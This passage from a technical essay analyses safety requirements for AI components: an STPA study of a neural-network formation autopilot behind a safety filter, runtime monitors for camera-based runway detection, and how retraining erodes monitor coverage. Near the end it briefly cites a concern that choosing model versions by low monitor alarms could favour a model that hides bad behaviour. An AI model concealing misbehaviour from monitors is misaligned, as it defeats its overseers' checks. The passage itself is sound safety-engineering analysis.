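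Hawkins sets two requirements on the model, five on data and none on a runtime monitor. The other derivation's nine requirements include three on the model's accuracy and none on data or training. The remaining six cover sensor fusion, confidence checks, calibration, drift and map updates. Under one confidence check, if the component's confidence that the car is inside the permitted area falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. No requirement ensures that a confidence of 0.80 corresponds to being right 80% of the time.

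One of the nine requirements sets a minimum accuracy of 99% and allows no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, there are 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy alone would permit 1,800 errors. If each wrong output counts as a false classification, the second limit permits only one error, which makes the accuracy figure superfluous. If an uninterrupted run of wrong outputs counts as one false classification, a single run lasting six minutes would satisfy both limits. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 10 kilometres in that time with hands-off driving available on the wrong road.

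Another requirement could itself create a hazard. If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less until calibration is restored. A wrong drift reading could therefore make the car slow dangerously on a motorway, and none of the nine requirements limits how often such readings may occur.

The Qualcomm engineers propose a check against the top-level risk. Developers would estimate the rate of undesired events in validation and compare it with a target such as one per million kilometres. If the rate is too high, they would tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This would correct a badly chosen threshold, whereas the use case's 0.90 stays fixed until someone reconsiders the requirement. Demonstrating that target at 95% confidence would take about 3 million kilometres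 of testing without an event, and potentially as many again after each change.

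## A neural-network autopilot behind a safety filter: where the requirements fall

The detectors in the earlier cases reported to a controller, which gave the command. A neural-network autopilot gives the commands itself, so the unsafe control actions are the AI component's own. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to such an autopilot before its development began. They analysed a flight test, Have Leash, that was still hypothetical.

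In Have Leash, a pilot flies the lead aircraft through a planned manoeuvre, and the network flies a second aircraft, the wingman, into formation with it. The wingman is either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Both carry a crew and can imitate the behaviour of other aircraft. Flights take place only by day and in clear weather, within altitude limits that rule out hitting the ground.

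The network learns by reinforcement learning. It issues commands in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, and adjusts over thousands to millions of attempts. A rejoin succeeds if the wingman stays within a set distance of its assigned position for a set time. Training uses no labelled images, so the rewards and the simulator determine what the network learns, as a dataset does for a detector.

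### A filter, an envelope monitor and a safety pilot

Run time assurance (RTA) checks a controller's commands during operation and changes the unsafe ones. In Have Leash, the RTA filter enforces a minimum separation from the lead aircraft and a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. If the network's command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged; otherwise, it sends the closest safe command.

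Let *w* be the command that the network wants and *x* the state of the two aircraft. The filter sends the command *u* that minimises

‖*w* − *u*‖², subject to *Bᵢ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every constraint *i*,

where *Bᵢ*(*x*, *u*) = d*hᵢ*/d*t* + *α*(*hᵢ*(*x*)).

Here *hᵢ* is a safety margin, positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary. The function *α* is zero at zero and increases with the margin. The constraint therefore allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the boundary.

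Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is the distance to the lead beyond the minimum separation and the limit on closing speed, *α*(*h*), is 0.1*h* per second. The network commands a closing speed of 15 m/s. When *h* is 400 metres, the limit is 40 m/s and the filter passes the command unchanged. When *h* is 100 metres, the limit is 10 m/s, so the filter reduces the command to 10 m/s. A real aircraft can't change speed instantly, so its margin must also account for its closing speed. A wingman just outside the minimum distance may already be closing too fast to avoid crossing it.

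The mathematical guarantee also assumes a safe starting point. The STPA found that someone might switch the filter off, then back on when the wingman was already too close. One resulting requirement is that the interface must check for this and warn the crew.

The second protection is the test aircraft's envelope monitor, which tracks quantities such as angle of attack, airspeed and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) and hands control to the safety pilot if one exceeds its limit. According to The Air Current, the VISTA's version monitors over 200 limits and did not change when the aircraft received the hardware and software for machine learning in 2022. The monitor doesn't check the distance to the lead.

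The safety pilot is the third protection and can take over at any time. However, the takeover command passes through the envelope monitor, so a fault in the monitor could block both protections. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the monitor to default to pilot control when it has a fault. The network, filter and monitor also receive the same position reports, so a single wrong report can cause errors in all three.

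### One hazard from accident to requirement

The analysis starts from five kinds of accident and six hazards. The table follows the hazard of flying too close to another aircraft, first through the network and then through the filter:

| Step | Network | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Someone dies or is injured | Same |
| Hazard | The aircraft violates minimum separation | Same |
| Safety constraint | The aircraft must keep minimum separation | Same |
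| Unsafe control action | The network sends the filter a command that would violate separation | The filter passes on a command that violates separation |
| Scenario | Training did not consider the safety constraints | The lead's position report is wrong |
| Requirement | Train with penalties for soft constraints and envelope limits, and/or use the filter during training | Check inputs against their history and aircraft limits, and alert the pilot to unreasonable ones |

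As STPA requires, Hobbs and colleagues list the network's unsafe command even though the filter is there to correct it. Negating that entry would require the network not to send such commands, or to send them only at some tolerable rate. They place the constraint on the filter instead, which must correct any command that would violate separation or the geofence. For the network, they require only a way of training it.

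A developer could easily meet this training requirement by including a penalty too small to have any effect, or by leaving out penalties and training with the filter switched on. Neither option limits how often the finished network issues an unsafe command. The flight test might have helped to settle whether to train with the filter, because its objectives included evaluating one network trained with it and another trained without it.

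### Eighty-six requirements by addressee

Of the appendix's 86 numbered requirements, 44 concern signals within the wingman and 42 concern what the lead sends to it. The count below, which is not in the paper, assigns each requirement once, to the first part or person with a duty under it. "The wingman" and "the lead" count as equipment unless the text refers to a pilot. Requirements that name nobody count under the equipment concerned, except those about briefings, which count under people.

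| Addressee | Signals within the wingman | From lead to wingman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network behaviour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Training | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Filter | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Envelope monitor | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| People | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Other equipment | 11 | 35 | 46 |
| All | 44 | 42 | 86 |

More than half of the requirements fall on other equipment, mainly because the analysis treats each item in the lead's position report separately. Speed, acceleration, fuel and wind each have their own entries, and 25 of these requirements begin with the same sentence about checking instruments before takeoff. The left-hand column is therefore more informative. Of the 44 requirements there, the filter has the most, but only 12, and the network and its training together have nine.

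The totals depend somewhat on the counting rule. If each shared requirement counted under every part it names, the filter's total would rise from 12 to 17 and the network's would stay at six. The requirements to tolerate small delays in position updates and not to move to an unsafe position are placed on the wingman as a whole, but both could arguably belong to the network, since the network flies the wingman. Counting them there would raise the network's total to eight.

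Two of the network's six requirements concern clock synchronisation. The others cover a default output after a fault, notifying the pilot of faults, having enough time to record data, and tolerating a reasonable amount of noise or missing data. Only the last concerns how well the network flies. A network that constantly steered towards the lead aircraft could meet all six.

Two of the three training requirements are almost identical and call for the network to learn to stay within the envelope limits under noise. None of the three specifies how closely the simulator must match the real aircraft, although the network learns everything from the simulator. The control structure shows the network as a single box, so the analysis has few places where such a requirement could arise.

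Hobbs and colleagues state that the appendix is work in progress. Its tables cover only seven of the 17 signals within the wingman and leave out, for example, the signal the crew uses to change the network's settings. The final distribution could therefore differ.

### Soft safety constraints

Four constraints describe in more detail how the wingman should fly near the lead. Hobbs and colleagues call them soft safety constraints, meaning desirable but not strictly enforced. They are meant to shape what the network learns, and the safety pilot watches for violations in flight.

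| Soft constraint | Distance from lead | Limit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lead | Under 500 ft | Nose at least 50 ft behind the lead's tail, and less than 90° off the line behind it | Complete |
| Stay low enough for the pilot to see the lead | Under 500 ft | At or below the lead's altitude | Excludes equal altitude |
| Fly smoothly | 100–300 ft | Closing speed below 10 ft/s | Omits the limit of 10 ft/s |
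| Avoid the lead's jet wash | Any | At least 50 ft from its path over the last 60 seconds | None |

The first can be tested directly. The distance between nose and tail is the horizontal distance between the aircraft multiplied by the cosine of the angle, minus the length of the parts of both aircraft that lie in between. Suppose these parts total 50 feet. At a distance of 300 feet, the wingman complies at 60°, where the gap is 100 feet, but not at 80°, where the gap is about 2 feet.

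There is good reason not to enforce these limits rigidly, because the risk depends on how long a violation lasts. Hobbs and colleagues explain that passing quickly through jet wash may do no harm, while staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Losing sight of the lead for a few seconds can also be safe. But none of the four constraints specifies how long is acceptable. A limit such as "no more than two seconds in any minute" (an invented figure) would still allow brief violations and give testers something to measure.

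Jet wash also shows that "soft" doesn't always mean minor. It is a listed cause of loss of control, which is one of the six hazards, and the filter doesn't account for it. The envelope monitor may react, but only once the aircraft is outside its limits. Until then, prevention depends on the pilot's attention and on the network's learned behaviour, which is the first defence but has no acceptance criterion.

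### Traceable but not measurable

Hobbs and colleagues link the requirements to unsafe control actions and scenarios. Of the 44 requirements within the wingman, 37 are also labelled with a hazard, but only one of the 42 on the lead's signals is, so a reader has to infer the hazard for the others from the scenario. SMIRK's numerical thresholds were not derived from the safety goal, whereas Have Leash's requirements have a derivation but contain no quantities except numbers of redundant channels. The word "reasonable" or a variant of it appears in 34 of the 86 requirements, and 24 refer to "acceptable operational bounds". Thirty-five include an instruction to follow a contingency plan, but the plans do not exist yet.

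The links contain errors too. Under ten of the requirements, the lead should report a bad value of some other quantity, such as fuel or airspeed, as an invalid orientation rate. This is evidently a copying mistake, since the general template in the main text is correct. A tester who followed the wording would pass a system that sent the wrong warning.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge the missing numbers in part. They want the design process to set acceptable rates at which the filter misses unsafe commands and changes safe ones, along with the filter's operating frequency and its tolerance of noise and delay. That order of work is sensible for a system that nobody has designed, but until those values exist, engineers can use the analysis to decide what to test, but not to determine whether the system has passed.

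One requirement in the appendix is that the wingman "shall perform a reasonableness check on the lead position" and follow a contingency plan if the error is too large. A measurable version could look like this, again with invented values:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Context | Daylight rejoin, wingman within 150 m of the lead |
| Condition | The lead's reported position is wrong by more than 10 m |
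| Metric | Time until the wingman flags the report as invalid |
| Threshold | At most 0.5 seconds |
| Window | One fault, from its start until the flag |
| Permitted failure probability | 1 fault in 100 |
| Confidence | 95% |

Testers could demonstrate this with 299 independent injected faults and no failures. The faults should include slow drifts, because a check that only compares each report with the previous one would catch a sudden jump but miss an error that grows by a metre per second. As with a detector, a second requirement would have to limit false alarms.

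The 10 metres and 0.5 seconds also need justification. Suppose the designers add a buffer of 15 metres to the minimum separation. An error of up to 10 metres may go unflagged, and a larger one may last half a second. If the wingman closes at the soft limit of 10 ft/s, or about 3 m/s, it covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the total of 11.5 metres fits within the buffer. At 20 m/s, the total is 20 metres, which exceeds the buffer.

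The measurable requirement therefore depends on a closing speed that nothing strictly enforces. Even the soft limit does not apply beyond 300 feet (about 91 metres). The designers would have to make the filter enforce a limit on closing speed, enlarge the buffer or require a faster check. This choice isn't visible in the original wording, because a check could be called "reasonable" at any closing speed.

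### The case for an independent filter

Hobbs and colleagues argue that testing a complex autopilot by flying it could take hundreds of billions of hours. The filter is completely independent of the network, so the network can pursue the mission while the filter handles safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the longer version of this argument. Verifying the filter is generally simpler because engineers can ignore the mission's objectives. The work doesn't grow with the network's complexity, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the network changes.

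The paper's opening example is strong, although it involves a human pilot. In May 2016, a student in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up without needing to determine why the controls were in the wrong position, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

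In the same tutorial, however, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model of the aircraft become invalid when the real aircraft deviates significantly from it. They also say that the filter should add to confidence in safety, but that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary. The 86 requirements provide little basis for that confidence, because they include no test of its flying that the network could fail.

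### Later flights and simulations

A related safety filter has since flown on the VISTA. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 test points flown in September 2024. The filter, Guardrails, supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and load factor. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, instead of searching for the closest safe command. The backup's share rises towards 100% as the safety margin approaches zero.

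In one test of these limits, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it did. In another, the load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter's commands stayed within this range, but the measured load factor exceeded it by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the filter's model. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a 100% success rate. An acceptance criterion would have to specify whether the requirement applies to the command or to the force on the pilot, because that determines whether the 100% figure is right.

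Even if the tests were independent, fourteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence, though the pilots were making the tests harder than normal flying. The flights did not test avoiding other aircraft, the filter's main task in Have Leash, which Singletary and colleagues leave to future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) proposes a filter for both tasks.

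Learned controllers have also flown on the VISTA. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes tests of AI algorithms in the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* reports that a safety pilot was on board for the programme's first live flights and that the team found some differences from the simulated results. Those differences support adding a requirement on the simulator. On a smaller scale, *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes combining a learned controller with a filter on small drones standing in for spacecraft.

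A recent simulation raises a harder problem for relying on the filter for safety. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) studied drones that must stay 100 metres apart while their satellite-based position readings are wrong by up to 60 metres in each direction. The network had been trained with correct positions. Zongo and Wei compared two remedies, both based on the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported positions. One uses that situation to filter the network's commands, and the other gives it to the network as input and leaves the commands unfiltered.

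Filtering the commands made no measurable difference. Correcting the input reduced the average number of violations per simulation run from 0.24 to 0.02, although with accurate positions it increased the average from 0.02 to 0.08. Zongo and Wei explain that their command filter looks only one second ahead, so its interventions can disrupt the manoeuvres the network has learned for resolving conflicts over many steps.

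They still credit the command filter with a formal guarantee that the better-performing alternative lacks. But violations continued with the filter, so some of the guarantee's assumptions must not have held in the simulation. One possible cause is the filter's assumption that the other drone will hold its speed for the next second. The result may not apply to Have Leash, because this filter could choose only between slowing down, holding speed and speeding up. However, it shows that a filter's benefit can depend on its model and on the situation, and that much of the safety may come from the network's own behaviour.

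*Learning When to Act* (2026) found that rewards alone could not replace a filter during training, so the two options joined by "and/or" in the training requirement are probably not interchangeable. In one pendulum-balancing variant, the filter intervened in 80.6% of steps and the system in effect became a conventional controller.

None of the 86 requirements would rule out a similar result in Have Leash. A limit on how often the filter may change the network's commands in a normal rejoin would rule it out, and would give testers a requirement that the network could pass or fail. The metric would be easy to collect, because Hobbs and colleagues already require the aircraft to record when the filter is active.

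## Vision-based landing: how much safety one runtime monitor can carry

Have Leash's filter compares an aircraft's position with a boundary. Monitoring a camera-based detector is harder, because nothing on board supplies the correct answer. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for such a detector and measured what they caught. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image, so a misplaced box can lead to a wrong position.

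### Three kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it looks for | What it checks in the landing study |
|---|---|---|
| Domain monitor | Conditions outside the operational design domain | The aircraft's position and attitude |
| Input monitor | Images unlike the training images | Brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges |
| Model monitor | Signs that the network is failing on this image | Values inside the network |

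Dario and colleagues call these ODD, OOD (out-of-distribution) and OMS (out-of-model-scope) monitors. The ODD monitor applies fixed rules, which engineers can verify and have certified. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° of its centreline and banked by no more than 10°, with similar limits on the other angles. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor does not check this because the dataset has no weather records.

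The other two monitors learn from data. The input monitor records the usual range of its four image properties in the training set and rejects any image with an extreme value for one of them. SMIRK's out-of-distribution check was a more elaborate input monitor. The model monitor records the values in the network's last layer before the output for each correct detection. It groups these values and sets upper and lower limits for each group. In operation, it rejects detections whose values fall outside the limits of every group.

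The monitors work in series. The first two can reject an image before the network processes it, and the third checks the result.

### What the monitors caught

The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some taken from outside the permitted landing cone. Each image contained one runway. A result counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a false box, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 0.7 (IoU).

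The first three columns use measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), expressed per 100 images. The last column is a recomputation and gives the share of errors caught:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Correct results rejected | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23% |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20% |
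| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. They caught 9.7 errors per 100 images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 8.2. Among the images that passed all three monitors, 17.7% produced an error, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

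The input monitor is the weakest by this comparison. Of the images it rejects, 21% produce errors, hardly more than the 20% in the whole test set. Of the images the model monitor rejects, 38% produce errors, so this monitor picks out images on which the network is more likely to fail.

The domain monitor's figure is only 22%, but the monitor is also justified because the developers have no evidence that the network works outside the permitted cone. The system should not rely on the network there, even when it happens to be right. Some of the 15.9 "correct results rejected" would therefore be necessary to meet a requirement to stay within the domain.

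Combining monitors gives nearly additive gains, which Dario and colleagues see as evidence that the three complement each other. The gain from using all three is about three quarters of the sum of their individual gains, so the monitors also catch some of the same errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability achieved so far is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, and better ones might do considerably better.

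The network's recall of 78.1% does not match the published error rate of 20.2% of images. With one runway per image, that recall implies errors in at least 21.9% of images. The two figures may come from different confidence thresholds.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. A monitor that detects unusual images perfectly may therefore miss many errors. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images in five ways at three strengths. The table shows a selection for the input monitor, with the last two columns recomputed:

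| Test images | Images with an error | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 20.2% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 16% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise, slight | 31.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 100% | 100% |

Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the network's errors, but the monitor rejects almost the same share of images as it did without the blur. Apparently this blur changes the details the network relies on without much affecting the four measured properties. With slight noise, the network still gets 68% of the images right, but the monitor rejects practically all of them. The monitor's perfect score in the last two rows means little, since a monitor that rejected every image without measuring anything would score the same.

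Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rates because such degradation is rare in practice. That is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land. Rejecting images taken in fog is also correct for this system because its domain excludes fog.

The model monitor did much worse on strong noise, catching 6% of the errors. It checks the network's detections, so it probably has nothing to check when the network detects no runway.

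A requirement such as "the monitor shall detect 99% of out-of-distribution images" is measurable, but it doesn't limit the errors that reach the landing system. To count those errors, testers have to run the network and the monitor together. They also need to separate hazardous errors from harmless ones, which the landing study does not do. It counts a box with an overlap of 0.69 as an error even if the resulting position is good enough to land safely.

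### The arithmetic of relying on a monitor

Monitor coverage is the share of the AI component's hazardous errors that the monitor catches in time. The rate of the remaining errors is

residual hazard rate = hazardous-error rate × (1 − coverage).

If a model makes 10⁻³ hazardous errors an hour and the monitor catches 95% of them, the residual rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. To meet a target of 10⁻⁸ an hour, the limit in the lane-centring case, the monitor could miss only one error in 100,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require testing the monitor on about 300,000 independent errors without a miss, by the formula for tests without failures.

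A better model reduces the burden on the monitor:

| Model's hazardous errors per hour | Coverage needed for 10⁻⁸ | Errors to test without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99.999% | About 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% | About 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 299 |

Splitting the claim this way saves no testing in ordinary operation. A model that makes one error per 1,000 hours takes 300 million hours to make 300,000 errors. Demonstrating the 10⁻⁸ target directly, by operating the whole system without a hazardous failure, would take the same 300 million hours.

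Testing can be shortened only by producing errors faster, through simulation or fault injection. These errors must resemble those in service and occur in similar proportions. If 2% of a model's real errors come from low sun and the test set contains none of these, the monitor could pass every test and still miss that 2%.

### Shared failures, false alarms and time

A shared failure is a fault that causes the model's error and also prevents the monitor from catching it. Suppose a dirty lens causes 1% of the model's errors and also prevents the monitor from detecting them. Coverage then cannot exceed 99%, even if the monitor catches every other error. With 10⁻³ errors an hour, the residual rate is at least 10⁻⁵ an hour, a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ target. Adding a second monitor that uses the same camera doesn't remove this limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists software,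 communication, calibration and power supply among the other things redundant components may share.

False alarms can cause harm too, because the response has its own risks. If a car brakes hard without cause once in 100 hours and one such event in 10,000 injures somebody, false alarms cause 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour, which the total risk has to include. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping is not always safe, for instance when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

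False alarms can be hard to identify. If the crew takes over after an alarm and lands safely, the alarm may still have been necessary. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for independent labels of failures or their precursors. For landing, testers could base these labels on a separate measurement of the aircraft's position.

An alarm also has to leave the crew enough time to respond. At an assumed approach speed of 70 m/s, an aircraft 3 nautical miles from the runway has 79 seconds left, but at 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) it has about two. An alarm at the inner end of the permitted cone may therefore come too late, even though the error would count as caught in an image-by-image test.

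### A complete monitor requirement

The following requirements cover these points for the landing system. All values are invented. A hazardous error is a calculated position that is wrong by more than 10 metres for at least one second.

| Subject | Requirement | Evidence for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on the monitor | The detector causes a hazardous error in at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 2,995 approaches without one |
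| Coverage | The monitor catches at least 99% of hazardous errors | 299 independent errors, none missed |
| Shared failures | The system catches at least 99% of each fault that affects detector and monitor alike | 299 injected faults of each kind, none missed |
| False alarms | At most 1 error-free approach in 100 has an alarm | 299 error-free approaches without an alarm |
| Reaction time | The alarm sounds within 1 second of the start of the error, and the crew has control 3 seconds later | Timing in every coverage test, with late alarms counted as misses |
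| Availability | Camera guidance remains available throughout at least 97% of approaches within the domain | 99 approaches without an interruption |
| Changes | The tests apply only to the tested versions of detector, monitor and camera | A repeat of the affected tests after each change |

The first two rows together limit uncaught hazardous errors to 1 in 100,000 approaches. The first row constrains the detector, but the monitor requirement would be incomplete without it. Observing 299 naturally occurring hazardous detector errors in flight would take about 299,000 approaches, so most of the evidence for the monitor's coverage would have to come from simulation.

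The timing also affects the operational design domain. At 70 m/s, the aircraft travels 280 metres in four seconds, nearly twice the distance left at the inner end of the cone. Either camera guidance would have to end earlier or the response would have to be automatic. This conflict would be easy to miss if the requirement did not include a reaction time.

### FAME: a safety argument built around the monitor

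Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose basing most of the safety argument on a monitor. They consider perfect validation of a neural network before deployment futile. Their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), instead checks the network's observable behaviour against formal rules.

Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. Software then generates the monitor's code from the rule. The tested rule requires the system to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

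Yang and Wang tested a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these violations (93.5%).

The claim of detecting "93.5% of critical safety violations" is broader than the figures support. With 29 of 31 detected, the true detection rate could be as low as 81% at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of difficult driving. Yang and Wang give 3.6% as the upper limit on the false-alarm rate per ordinary scenario, which would allow about two false alarms an hour if a scenario lasts a minute. They report no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult scenarios in which the detector complied with the rule.

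The definition of failure also favours the monitor, because a failure is a violation of the rule that the monitor checks. In one published example, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The monitor raised an alarm, but nothing in the example indicates that the car would have hit anyone. The test did not measure how many violations would have led to a collision, or how many alarms left enough time to brake. The 93.5% is therefore not monitor coverage as defined in the arithmetic above.

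The two misses are more informative than the 29 successes. In both, the detector classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a new rule: if an object is truly a pedestrian, the network must not call it a statue. A tester can check this in a simulator, which stores the true class of every object, but a monitor in a car has no such record. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that true labels are often unavailable in operation, so engineers use changes in the data as a proxy. To check the proposed rule, a monitor in a car would need a second source of information, such as another sensor with its own classifier, which would also make errors.

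FAME does better when the detector's outputs contradict one another. In another published example, glare made the detector miss a previously tracked pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected the disappearance. If the detector had never reported the pedestrian, its outputs would not have contradicted one another.

Yang and Wang also propose a route to certification under ISO 26262, which rates safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. They would pair a network performing an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. But if an ASIL D requirement is split between two parts and one meets only ASIL B, the standard requires the other to meet at least ASIL B too, and the two to be sufficiently independent. The network would therefore still need its own safety requirements and evidence.

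### Battery charge: a hazard that sensors can measure

Estimating battery charge is a more favourable case for a monitor. The neural network in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery can then overheat and, in the worst case, enter thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

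The monitor, which contains no AI, reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery reaches thermal runaway. It doesn't need to know the correct charge, because overcharging affects quantities that sensors measure directly. No comparably simple measurement shows that a pedestrian detector has missed someone.

A physical estimate of the charge could help the monitor detect more errors. Coulomb counting, a traditional method, adds up the current flowing into and out of the battery. If a 100 ampere-hour battery charges at 50 amperes for 12 minutes, its charge should rise by 10 percentage points. If the network's estimate rises by only 3, one of the two is wrong. The counter can also be wrong, since a current sensor that reads half an ampere too low would make it drift by 10 points in 20 hours. But engineers can calculate this drift in advance and correct the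 counter using the battery's voltage at rest. They can't calculate a neural network's errors in the same way, so a physical estimate makes a monitor easier to justify.

The justification still depends on separate sensors, but the study's monitor and network both use voltage and temperature. The study's fault-injection tests held single bits of the network's inputs at a fixed value, and faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors in the estimate. A voltage reading stuck at a normal value could therefore mislead the network and stop the monitor from detecting a rising voltage. The temperature check would still work, but it might react late. A second voltage sensor would address this at modest cost.

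*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* states that in such designs, the AI component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every one of the component's failure modes. In the study, the network keeps several, including those on constant offsets and on outputs that oscillate or get stuck at a plausible value. The tests did not include the monitor, whose effectiveness the study leaves to future work.

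The landing system could use a similar comparison. Its domain monitor already assumes that a GPS-like position is available, and engineers could use that position to calculate where the runway should appear in the image. The comparison would catch badly placed boxes that the other two monitors miss. But the check would then depend on GPS, which is a drawback if the camera is supposed to work when GPS fails.

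### When the model changes and the monitor does not

If the requirements set a threshold only for the monitor, they don't limit how often safety depends on it, and retraining the vision model can raise the residual hazard rate without violating a requirement. Retraining can also change the kinds of errors the model makes, so that the monitor's measured coverage no longer applies.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this second effect in simulation. A neural network drove a car, and a monitor with its own laser scanner and conventional software triggered emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, always with the same monitor. The table compares the second version with the fifth, averaged over four levels of traffic:

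| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Monitor coverage | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Further training made the network safer on its own but made the car less safe with the monitor running. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones was too difficult for the monitor. A prediction based on the monitor's coverage of the old network would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate.

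The number of successful interventions would also have misled the developers. It fell by 46%, from about 0.45 to 0.24 per kilometre, while crashes rose by 13%. A limit on how often the monitor intervenes is still useful, because it would reveal many kinds of deterioration. But the monitor intervenes only on errors it detects, so the limit can't replace a test of the network without the monitor.

The simulated car was unrealistically dangerous, and Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They also designed the test so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. They recommend testing the whole system after every change to the learned component, which is more work than testing the two parts separately.

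FAME's feedback loop might lead to a similar shift, since Yang and Wang suggest retraining the network on the violations its monitor has caught. If retraining fixed all 29 of these but neither of the two the monitor missed, coverage on the same scenarios would fall from 93.5% to zero. The system would be no less safe, because two failures would still go undetected. It would be less safe only if retraining introduced new failures that the monitor missed. A requirement should therefore set a maximum residual rate as well as a minimum coverage.

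*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a related risk for advanced AI in general. Developers who choose among versions of a model by how rarely the monitor triggers might select one that hides its bad behaviour better. The paper considers this effect probably minor and outweighed by the benefits of monitoring. It also recommends using different techniques for monitoring and training where possible, since the monitor is meant to catch what training failed to remove.

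Monitors that read a model's internal values can also become less accurate when the model is retrained, because retraining changes those values. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) documents such losses. Changes to the vehicle can similarly make a conventional safety filter less effective. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), an outdated filter allowed collisions mainly when the vehicle had weaker brakes or more mass. Updating the filter's parameters eliminated the collisions, but the filter then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

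Repeating every test after every change may be impractical. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) proposes identifying which certificates, filter parameters, timing limits and test cases a change invalidates. The new version can then run alongside the old one on real inputs before it receives full control.

### The case for trusting the simpler part

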